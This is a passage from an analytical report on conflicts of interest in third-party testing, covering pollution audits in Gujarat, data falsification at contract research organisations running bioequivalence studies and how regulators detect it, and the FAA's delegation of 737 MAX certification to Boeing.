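| Staff face a cooling-off period | A job with the client soon after the test | The fee and the next contract |

**Assignment** helps most, because it brings V in the condition close to zero. The three-client tester would no longer lose $20,000 by reporting a failure, so even an expected penalty of $3,000 would make honest reporting more profitable. The client could still offer a secret payment of more than $3,000, so assignment needs back-checks too. Assigning testers by lottery is safer than letting an official pick them, since companies could lobby the official.

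**Pooled fees** are weak if companies still choose their tester. Stations in New York couldn't compete on price because it was fixed, and they apparently competed on leniency instead. The regulator also has to set the fee high enough to pay for the work. The pool in the Gujarat experiment consisted of money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't show how easily a regulator could collect the money from industry. A levy based on a company's size seems better than a charge per test, which might encourage companies to test less.

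**Rotation** does not remove the incentive to be lenient. False reporting was widespread in Gujarat even though its three-year limit was in force throughout. A tester who must give up a client after three years has less future income from that client to protect, but a reputation for leniency still helps to attract the next one. In 2002, American lawmakers considered requiring companies to rotate their financial auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea, but it did not become law.

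**A ban on result-dependent pay** requires few resources and is hard to object to. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required payment for ratings up front, so that an issuer could not wait for the rating before deciding whether to pay. This keeps the current fee from depending on the result, but a tester may still favor a client to win the next contract. A regulator should word the ban to allow bonuses for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, which depends on how well a report matches a back-check.

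**Cooling-off periods** address a problem the other rules don't cover, which is that a tester whose fee is secure may still hope for a job with the client. In the Industrial Bio-Test case, for instance, one man went back to work for Monsanto. A wait of a year or two would make such moves less attractive, though it could also discourage good engineers from becoming testers.

None of these rules covers other services that the tester sells to the same company. In Gujarat, audit firms also worked as environmental consultants, and plants that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit. A company could reward a lenient report with a consulting contract, so a regulator that assigns testers should stop them from selling other services to the companies they test.

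### Objections to taking away the company's choice

Cost is the obvious objection. The new fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the back-checks cost extra. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive and left out some of the plants' costs of cutting pollution. Part of the higher fee paid for measurements that auditors should have been taking anyway. Repeating a flight test or a study in 36 volunteers costs far more than taking another water sample, so a regulator of aircraft or drugs would have to use back-checks sparingly.

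Loss of expertise is a more serious problem in aviation. If Downer is right that good judgment comes from working closely with a technology, an outsider drawn by lottery will understand a new aircraft less well than the manufacturer's own engineers. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assignments of more than a year for them. A longer assignment gives the tester time to become friendly with the client, but this is much less dangerous if the client can neither end the assignment early nor renew it. The manufacturer's engineers could also keep producing the evidence while an assigned outsider repeats a few of the most important calculations.

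A lottery can also assign a tester who is poorly suited to the job. The auditors in Gujarat were nearly interchangeable because they all measured the same standard pollutants at similar plants, but a laboratory that is excellent at measuring one drug in blood may have no reliable method for another. The regulator can limit the draw to testers qualified for the job, and perhaps let the company reject one who has a conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor. This works if a dozen firms are qualified, but with a new technology there may be only two, and a draw between them gives little protection if the company already employs both on other projects.

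Defenders of company choice also argue that testers protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues examined this in a second paper from Gujarat, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013). They measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen. Fifteen reported less pollution than the back-checks found, by a statistically significant margin in seven cases, but a few were close to accurate. Audit fees were 12 percent higher at the 75th percentile of accuracy than at the 25th, though with so few firms this difference could be due to chance. Plants that used the more accurate auditors also suffered fewer costly penalties.

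According to the researchers, relatively clean plants pay for an honest auditor to show the regulator that they have nothing to hide. This demand means that honest testers can survive even in a bad market. But the plants that most need an honest audit have the least reason to buy one, and the average reported figure in the same market was still well below the true one.

Reputation might work better with a few large testers, each with a lot to lose. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market, as one would expect if competition makes raters more lenient. A regulator could therefore limit the number of licences. But it might then be as reluctant to suspend a large tester as the FAA may be to suspend a large ODA holder, and testers who knew this would have less to fear.

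## Detecting false or careless results

A tester with an assigned client and a secure fee can still accept a secret payment, or save money by skipping measurements. Whether penalties deter this depends on p, the chance that someone catches a false report. Regulators can raise p in several ways, each of which works better against some kinds of falsehood than others.

### What each check can find

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
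|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing records, contradictions, implausible numbers | Invented records that agree with one another |
| Announced inspection | Poor equipment, training and procedures | Whatever staff can tidy away before the visit |
| Unannounced inspection | Private notes, hidden files, ordinary working habits | Past misconduct that left no trace |
| Repeat testing | A wrong measurement or a substandard product | Whether the first tester lied or made a mistake |
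| Retained samples | What the sponsor shipped, or what a stored blood sample contains | Swaps that staff made before storing the sample |
| Statistical screening | Copied data, or results that shift oddly partway through a study | Invented data with realistic variation |
| Whistleblowers | Who did it, how, and where to find the evidence | Fraud that every insider keeps quiet about |

A laboratory can receive a mild inspection result even if its data are false. In the talk *Data Integrity and Data Quality in Application Submissions*, Cui (2022), an FDA official, warned that neither of the two milder inspection classes means that a site's data are reliable. In one of Cui's examples, a site received only "voluntary action indicated", although a notebook page in its freezer room listed volunteers whose blood results matched. The FDA still recommended repeating all of that contract research organization's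 studies.

*Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2024) lists several tricks a clinic could use, including giving volunteers the original drug on both occasions. The reserve tablets described earlier would not expose this, because they would be genuine. To detect it, someone would have to count the leftover tablets.

Stored blood is more revealing because another laboratory can measure it again, which would expose concentrations that the first laboratory made up. But blood samples deteriorate, and Cui lists re-measurement as an option only if the site has kept the samples and they are stable. Re-measurement also can't detect whether staff have put one volunteer's blood in another's tube, because the second result will match the first. Two Indian CROs, Semler and Panexcell, defended their data partly by pointing to repeat measurements that matched the originals, and the FDA rejected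 this argument both times. A DNA test could in principle show whose blood was in the tube.

Repeating the whole study at another CRO is the surest way to learn whether a generic drug is absorbed properly. But it is slow and expensive, and it exposes more healthy people to a drug they don't need. Passing the second study also does not show whether the first was honest.

### Blood curves that match too well

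After a dose, the amount of drug in a volunteer's blood rises, peaks and falls. The shape of this curve depends on the person's weight, digestion and liver, and it varies somewhat even when the same person takes the same tablet twice. Two people may reach the same peak, but their drug levels are very unlikely to match at all 18 blood draws. Two measurements of the same blood should match closely, so near-identical curves suggest that the laboratory measured one person's blood twice and recorded the results under two names.

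*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes how a laboratory might rescue a failing study by reusing samples. The laboratory measures the first volunteers' samples and sees that the generic is doing badly. It then measures some of those samples again under the names of later volunteers, with the labels for the generic and the original switched, and perhaps dilutes a few. If the generic's peak was 70 percent of the original's, switching the labels turns the ratio into 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 143 percent. The two groups together then average roughly 100 percent.

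One Panexcell study looks very much like this. A generic normally passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio lies between 80 and 125 percent. During an inspection, the FDA asked the company to calculate the results separately for the first and second halves of its 24 volunteers:

| Volunteers | Generic's peak as a share of the original's | 90% confidence interval | Passes? |
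|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 71.3% | 64.8–78.4% | No |
| 13 to 24 | 141.8% | 124.3–161.8% | No |
| All 24 | 100.5% | 86.9–116.3% | Yes |

The combined figure is a geometric mean, √(71.26 × 141.80) ≈ 100.5. Inverting the first group's ratio gives 140.3 percent, very close to the second group's 141.80. The fit is looser for the total amount absorbed, where inverting the first group's 85.4 percent gives 117, compared with 126.9 in the second group. Switched labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. Chance is a much worse explanation, though, because there is no medical reason for the thirteenth volunteer to differ from the twelfth.

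### Screening software

The 36-volunteer study described earlier would produce 72 curves and therefore 72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 pairs, too many for reviewers to compare by eye. The FDA has a program, DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny), to help find suspicious pairs. Regulators have also made extensive use of two sets of routines that Fuglsang later published. One, SaToWIB, ranks every pair of curves by similarity so that a reviewer can plot and inspect the closest pairs.

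The other, called Buster, looks for changes over the course of a study. It adds the volunteers one at a time and recalculates the result after each. In an honest study the ratio fluctuates at first and then settles. In a rescued study it may move steadily towards failure and then turn back at about the point where the switching began.

A single match proves little. If one genuine pair in a thousand looked suspiciously alike, the 36-volunteer study would contain two or three such pairs by chance. FDA reviewers therefore look for other evidence. In a case that Ren describes, they went through every generic application with studies from the suspect laboratory. Some products had failed in a larger study at another CRO but passed in a smaller one at the suspect laboratory. That is odd, because a larger study gives a narrower confidence interval, which makes it easier for a good generic to pass.

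The tools have serious limits. Schütz quotes the FDA acknowledging that there are no practical guidelines on how similar two people's curves can be before reviewers should doubt them. The agency plans to use machine learning to improve on DABERS. Schütz adds that none of the existing methods is a formal statistical test, so two competent reviewers may disagree. If a CRO runs a study in separate groups of volunteers, the groups may differ by chance.

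A dishonest CRO can also adapt to screening. Copying blood samples takes little effort, and a laboratory that expected screening could add random variation to the copies, or run the published screening routines itself before handing over the data. Screening probably works best against fraud that people committed before they knew about the screening.

Sponsors could do much of this work earlier. Schütz recommends that they ask the CRO for its full data and screen them before applying for approval. Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni To Manufacturers* reports that the head of the FDA's drug centre gave similar advice, telling manufacturers to look for profiles that are "too similar". A sponsor may already be selling the drug by the time the FDA finds a problem, but loses only one study if it finds the problem before applying.

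### The main CRO cases

The table shows how long the FDA took to issue a public notice in each case, counting from a call, inspection or letter that led to it. The gaps range from four months to about two years. FDA inspectors had already visited some of these companies before the dates shown.

| CRO | Starting point | Public notice | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetero | Employee's call, June 2009 | July 2011 | 25 months |
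| Semler | Inspection, October 2015 | April 2016 | 6 months |
| Panexcell and Synchron | Inspections, November 2019 | September 2021 | 22 months |
| Synapse | FDA letter, February 2024 | June 2024 | 4 months |
| Raptim | Inspection, April 2023 | March 2025 | 23 months |

The gap for Synapse is too short, because FDA staff must have analysed the data before they wrote the letter. The gap for Raptim may also be too short, because the FDA drew its conclusions from several inspections between 2019 and 2023 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO*).

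**Cetero.** Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation, describes a Cetero Research laboratory in Houston that measured drugs in blood. The company paid its chemists based on how many batches of measurements, or "runs", they completed, and some doubled or tripled their income this way. In April 2009 Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the measuring instruments, told the company through a lawyer that many chemists were falsifying data. He had photographs showing that colleagues had switched control samples between runs, and information about a hidden filing system for failed runs.

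Briscoe called the FDA in June but then decided not to talk. A few days later, Cetero told the agency about his allegations and hired an outside auditor. Cetero Research (2011) presented this as self-reporting. According to CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA's actions 'difficult to understand'*, the company said six chemists had misstated dates to get paid for weekend hours they hadn't worked. FDA inspectors later confirmed Briscoe's main allegations.

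One of those inspectors, Patrick Stone, had visited the laboratory many times over the previous decade. Other CROs gave him a lot of paperwork about failed runs and adjustments. Cetero's records were remarkably clean, but something was often missing, and he later thought the FDA should have asked why.

About 100 drugs on the American market, 81 of them generics, had relied at least partly on the suspect work. The FDA withdrew none and refused to name them. Under its 2012 agreement with Cetero, drug companies had to repeat the older tests or re-measure stored blood, while an independent audit was enough for studies from March 2008 to August 2009. By spring 2013 the agency had received new evidence on 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21, without finding any difference between a generic and its original.

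**GVK Biosciences.** The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, pulled seven Cetero-tested medicines from the market. It acted on a much larger scale against GVK Biosciences, a CRO in Hyderabad. French inspectors found that its staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for at least five years. According to Schütz, details from a whistleblower helped the inspectors.

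The EMA no longer trusted any data from the site, even though false heart recordings don't make blood measurements false. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) explains that too many staff had taken part in the falsification for too long. The agency reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines. About 300 had enough evidence from elsewhere, and it recommended suspending around 700. Medical Xpress' *EU suspends sale of 700 generic drugs made in India* (2015) reported that the European Commission confirmed the decision in July 2015 and gave member countries until August 20 to carry it out.

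During a surprise inspection of Semler Research in Bangalore, FDA staff found a spreadsheet on the company's server that described swapping blood samples. One entry replaced the sample of volunteer 41, who had taken the test product, with that of volunteer 10, who had taken the original. The list covered 20 pairs in one study. Semler plotted the listed pairs at the FDA's request, and their curves were almost identical.

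Semler later sued the FDA for $50 million, claiming that a rogue employee, working with former colleagues at a competitor, had planted the spreadsheet during a lunch break (Brennan, 2018, *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet, and now a $50m Lawsuit*). Even if the spreadsheet was planted, that would not explain why the curves matched. Semler's own outside auditors found no direct evidence of swapping, but they saw the same trends in the data and could not explain them physiologically. Semler also said that the FDA had inspected one of its facilities six times before, which, if true, suggests that routine inspections can miss such problems.

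Sponsors had to repeat the studies elsewhere. The FDA also gave the affected generics a "BX" rating, as its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016) announced. This rating means that there is not enough evidence to show that a generic can replace the original. Doctors can still prescribe a BX drug, but the FDA does not recommend that pharmacists substitute it automatically. The World Health Organization and the EMA then took their own action.

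FDA staff inspected the Indian companies Panexcell and Synchron in the same week, according to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021). Besides the study that split into two halves, Panexcell had one in which several pairs of volunteers had overlapping curves. Inspectors discussed both studies with Panexcell but did not cite them on the official inspection form. FDA reviewers then found similar anomalies in eleven more Panexcell studies.

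Panexcell replied that the variation was normal, that it was a small company and might have missed errors through ignorance, and that most of the studies still passed once it removed the suspicious volunteers. But if a laboratory has falsified the results that look odd, there is not much reason to trust the ones that look normal. The FDA rejected all data from both companies. Between 100 and 200 generic applications lost their equivalence rating, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

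The European Medicines Agency found no adequate alternative data for any medicine Panexcell had tested and recommended suspending them all, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*. Fortune India reported that around 100 medicines tested by Synchron lacked adequate alternative data.

The FDA discovered the Synapse case when its own analysis of data in several applications found unexplained anomalies that indicated falsification. It asked companies with approved generics to plan repeat studies within 30 days and submit the results within about a year, or withdraw the approval, according to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024).

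European regulators had started earlier. Spain requested a review in July 2023, and the EMA recommended suspensions that December after an inspection found irregular data and inadequate computer systems. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports that more than 400 medicines were affected, of which about 35 had enough other evidence to avoid suspension. The agency exempted one more after some companies asked it to reconsider. The decision became binding in May 2024. According to EMA's *Synapse*, national authorities could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

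The suspicious studies at Raptim Research measured how a drug passes through skin, using donated human skin instead of volunteers. The laboratory cut each donor's skin into 20 pieces and recorded a curve of the drug's passage through each piece. The FDA (2025) found almost identical curves for pieces from supposedly different donors, in studies for different sponsors. Nearly all matching points differed by less than 20 percent, the limit below which Raptim's own procedures treated two measurements of one sample as consistent.

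Raptim argued that well-controlled experiments produce similar curves. But results varied widely between pieces of skin from the same donor, so it is hard to see why curves from different donors should match. An outside audit for Raptim reported no evidence that staff had reused samples. The FDA reasonably replied that it would not expect a laboratory's records to document how staff falsified data.

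Neither sponsor could have found these matches by screening its own study, because each had only one half of the pair, while the FDA had both. This is a strong argument for a regulator to do its own screening rather than leave it all to sponsors.

The agency rejected Raptim's skin studies outright. It is handling the company's studies in people case by case, and sponsors may be able to keep some of them by re-measuring the samples, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies*.

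### Should doubtful drugs stay on the market?

When the studies behind a generic already on sale prove unreliable, the EMA suspends the drug unless other evidence supports it or patients have no alternative, while the FDA usually leaves it on sale with a lower rating. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre at the time of the Cetero case, argued that withdrawing many drugs would alarm the public and that repeat studies carry risks. Her argument is reasonable for a drug with few competitors but weaker for a generic with many equivalents.

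Both agencies have repeatedly said they found no evidence of harm, but this is only mildly reassuring. If a blood-pressure tablet delivered a fifth less of its active ingredient than it should, a doctor would probably raise the dose without suspecting the tablet, and nobody would file a report. However, the completed Cetero reviews suggest that many drugs are good even though their studies were bad.

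### How many reports to back-check

A regulator that can't repeat every test has to decide how many to repeat. Let f be the share of reports that are false and c the chance that a back-check catches a false one. If each back-check is independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection in n back-checks is

P = 1 − (1 − f × c)ⁿ

If 5 percent of reports are false and a back-check catches 60 percent of those, f × c is 0.03 and P is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. P is then about 46 percent for 20 back-checks and 95 percent for 100.

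Despite the second figure, most false reports would go undetected. If the regulator receives 1,000 reports a year, 50 are false, and 100 back-checks will catch about three of them. The chance of catching any particular false report is 10% × 60%, or 6 percent, and this is the p that matters to a tester deciding whether to lie once. It would deter the tester with fifty equal clients in the earlier example, whose threshold was 2 percent, but not the tester with three, whose threshold was 33 percent.

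Independence is a strong assumption here, because fraud tends to cluster. At GVK, inspectors found irregularities in all nine trials they examined. If the 1,000 reports come from 20 laboratories with 50 each, and one laboratory falsifies everything while the others are honest, 5 percent of reports are still false. But the result of 20 back-checks now depends heavily on where the regulator makes them:

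| Where the 20 back-checks take place | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| All at one laboratory, chosen at random | 5% |
| Five at each of four laboratories | 20% |
| One at each of the 20 laboratories | 60% |

An agency that saves on travel by visiting fewer laboratories and checking many reports at each could therefore do much worse than the formula predicts. It would do better to check a few reports from every laboratory first and then, if it finds a problem, examine everything from that laboratory, as the FDA did with Panexcell.

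Clustering also affects the 60 percent figure. The formula treats each back-check of a false report as an independent chance to catch it. But a laboratory that always uses the same trick, such as swapping the blood before storing it, may defeat the same check every time. If a back-check always works against 60 percent of such laboratories and never against the rest, the chance of detection in the example can't rise above 60 percent, however many reports the regulator checks. A different kind of check, such as screening the curves or talking to a former employee, might catch the rest.

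### What the known cases leave out

The known cases include only the frauds that someone caught, so they can't establish that fraud is rare or that it mostly involves Indian laboratories and copied blood samples. Regulators now have software that finds copied curves, which makes that kind of fraud more likely to be caught. A laboratory that invents realistic numbers from scratch may never appear on the FDA's list. The inspectors' failure to find the fraud at Cetero shows that regulators can miss fraud for years, but it doesn't show how often they do.

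Figures from elsewhere vary widely because they measure different things. *Bioequivalence trials for the approval of generic drugs in Saudi Arabia* examined 590 trials submitted to the Saudi regulator. The regulator had rejected 51 of them, including 21 (under 4 percent of the total) over concerns about the study centre, which need not involve fraud. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined data on individual patients from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44 percent. Those trials were submitted to one medical journal, so the figure may be a bad guide to the work of commercial CROs.

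The same problem affects tests of the screening methods. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, had an analyst search a large trial for a fraudulent centre without knowing which one it was. This is a fair way to test software, but it requires a confirmed fraud, and confirmed frauds may be easier to find than others.

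A regulator could estimate the true rate of false reports by back-checking reports at random instead of choosing suspicious ones. If each back-check had a 60 percent chance of catching a false report, and 100 random back-checks caught three, the best estimate would be 3 ÷ (100 × 0.6), or 5 percent. With so few detections, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 14 percent, and clustering would widen it. Even 100 clean results would be compatible with a rate of nearly 5 percent. The estimate also depends on the catch rate, which nobody has measured for drug studies. A regulator could measure it for screening by mixing deliberately falsified data sets with genuine ones and counting how many its reviewers find.

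## Protecting designees from pressure: Boeing, 2009 to 2026

Back-checks and screening software look for false results, so they would have missed one of the most serious warnings about the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a malfunction in the aircraft's new flight-control software, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in its documents. At least four of the engineers who represented the FAA inside the company knew about it, but none reported it to the agency.

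Those engineers were unit members of the ODA that Boeing has held since 2009. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

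### How MCAS became more powerful

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. When Boeing updated the plane in the 2010s to compete with a new Airbus, it fitted larger engines in a different position, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. This matters because a wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Certification rules also govern how the controls should feel to a pilot as the aircraft approaches a stall.

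Boeing's answer was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, tightening turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to ordinary low-speed flight. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

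MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to cope with this easily. The new version of MCAS took about nine seconds to move the full 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who took ten seconds to react would let it run to the end. The original version would have stopped by itself after about two seconds. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

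Two senior managers approved the redesign in March 2016, more than three years after the simulator result. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the House committee's staff that he had not known about that result, or that MCAS depended on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

The day before the Indonesian crash, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight, MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention cutting the power. The following day, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In Ethiopia, another false reading triggered MCAS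 four times during a six-minute flight.

### Which plans the FAA kept

The 737 MAX project had dozens of certification plans, each covering part of the design. The FAA could keep a plan for its own engineers or delegate it to Boeing's unit members. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee took these figures from a timeline by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the Transportation Department's internal watchdog:

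| | 2013 | November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plans | 87 | 91 |
| Delegated to Boeing | 28 | 79 |
| Kept by the FAA | 59 | 12 |
| Share delegated | 32% | 87% |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the share that the FAA initially delegated slightly higher, at around 40 percent. Its members also found that the FAA at first kept some items, including the safety documents for MCAS, and delegated them later.

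Delegating more as a project goes on isn't necessarily careless. The FAA may settle the difficult questions early and leave routine findings to the company. But it has to reconsider if the design changes, and the office that had delegated MCAS didn't know that Boeing had made it more powerful. Three FAA offices dealt with MCAS:

| FAA office | Its job | What it knew about the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
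| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing's ODA and making the findings the FAA kept | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding what training pilots needed | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Flight testing | Its staff knew, because the redesign affected tests they took part in |

Some FAA staff knew about the redesign and did not tell their colleagues, so Boeing did not entirely hide it from the agency. But Boeing was responsible for updating the certification plans, and it did not do so.

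The Aircraft Evaluation Group's ignorance directly affected pilots. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the group agreed. As a result, pilots flew the aircraft for 17 months without knowing that MCAS existed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, but what the company told the group later became the subject of a criminal case.

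### How much pressure did unit members face?

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its unit members, then called authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the survey to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Teal and the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

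The first figure is hard to interpret because the committee variously writes that the 39 percent had experienced pressure, had perceived it, or had perceived potential pressure. None of these descriptions shows how many engineers signed something they should have refused. The second figure is probably more useful to a regulator. If nearly a third of unit members are afraid to report pressure, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that pressure is rare.

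Boeing had strong reasons to hurry and save money. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. A 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines obliged Boeing to cut the price of each MAX it delivered by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had placed firm orders for 200 aircraft and held options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

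One incident connects these incentives to MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA might require more certification work and pilot training. They decided to keep using the name inside the company but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee in a letter that the staff had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The letter omitted the plan to describe the software differently outside the company, which appears in the same record.

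The ODA structure may have made it easier for unit members to go along with such decisions. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that DERs knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had since disappeared. The ODA also put company managers between unit members and FAA specialists, partly so that the FAA would receive fewer enquiries. Boeing's procedures restricted what unit members could ask the FAA about directly. An engineer with doubts might therefore have been able to consult only colleagues who wanted the aircraft finished.

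### What nobody had to tell the FAA

The House committee documented four matters on which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests. Besides the ten-second simulator result and the description of MCAS, they were:

- **Repeated activation.** After a test flight in June 2016, a unit member questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations of MCAS, and what false sensor data would do. Colleagues concluded that MCAS did not really violate any requirement. Boeing made small adjustments, and the FAA never heard of the concern.
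- **A warning that didn't work.** The MAX was supposed to alert pilots if its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that this alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. A unit member accepted a plan to fix the software three years later, and Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash.

These cases are better evidence of poor disclosure than of pressure. In the 2016 case the engineer raised a concern, and colleagues explained it away without threatening anyone. The committee also acknowledges that not all four cases involved a breach of FAA rules. Boeing listed the simulator result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but had no specific duty to send them to the FAA.

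A regulator could therefore protect unit members perfectly from their managers and still not learn about a problem like this, so it also has to tell the company what to disclose. The alert is different because it was part of the approved design, and the FAA's acting head told the committee that Boeing had to deliver it in working order.

### Would FAA engineers have caught the fault?

The FAA had too few people to follow Boeing's work closely. The office that supervised Boeing's ODA had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 unit members, more than 60 per engineer. These engineers also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that some of them had limited experience of important technical aspects of the MAX.

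Its members thought that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, and they did not conclude that the FAA had delegated too much in principle. They believed that FAA specialists, had they fully understood MCAS, would probably have demanded a formal analysis because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

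This is plausible, but it is easier to say after two crashes. Several assumptions behind MCAS came from FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer might well have accepted them.

The four-second response is the clearest example. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before reacting, and manufacturers came to use the total to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. The reviewers found no studies to support the three-second figure, which goes back to at least 1968. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it.

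Boeing also used a doubtful argument about probability. It had to show that a hazardous failure of MCAS had a probability of no more than one in ten million. In doing so, it counted only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range when MCAS failed. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in 10,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers considered this method non-standard because the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. FAA engineers who read the calculation carefully would have been more likely to catch this than to catch the four-second assumption, which was in their own handbook.

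The rules for updating old designs also encouraged people to look at MCAS in isolation. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft need not reassess parts that the change does not affect. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. The DOT Office of Inspector General also found in 2021 that both had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

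Sam Graves and Garret Graves, Republican leaders on the House committee, drew a milder conclusion than its Democratic staff. In a statement carried by AJOT, they said the FAA had followed its process and based its decisions on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. They were right about the assumptions, but following the process is a weak defence of the FAA because the people running it did not know what the software did.

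Keeping a decision inside the FAA does not guarantee that it will be strict, either. The agency let Boeing leave out a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, accepting that it would be impractical and expensive to install. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to reply.

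Even after the crashes, Boeing seems to have influenced tests that the FAA ran itself. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that during recertification Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Fully informed FAA engineers would have had a good chance of noticing that one faulty sensor could make the flight software push the nose down repeatedly. They would have been much less likely to question the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. More FAA staff would have helped catch the sensor problem, but correcting the assumption required better research on how pilots behave.

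### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions directly address what went wrong with the MAX.

| Problem with the 737 MAX | What the statute requires |
|---|---|
| The FAA delegated MCAS without understanding it | The FAA must validate assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical design features |
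| Boeing chose its own unit members | The FAA must approve them at airliner manufacturers |
| Unit members reported pressure | Supervisors at these manufacturers face fines for interfering with unit members |
| Company procedures limited contact with the FAA | Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid unit members and FAA staff to talk to each other |
| Boeing kept important test results to itself | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail |
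| Boeing relied on a four-second response | Manufacturers must use realistic response times, based on evidence |
| Boeing promised Southwest a discount | Manufacturers may not offer buyers financial incentives tied to pilot training before the FAA has set the requirements |

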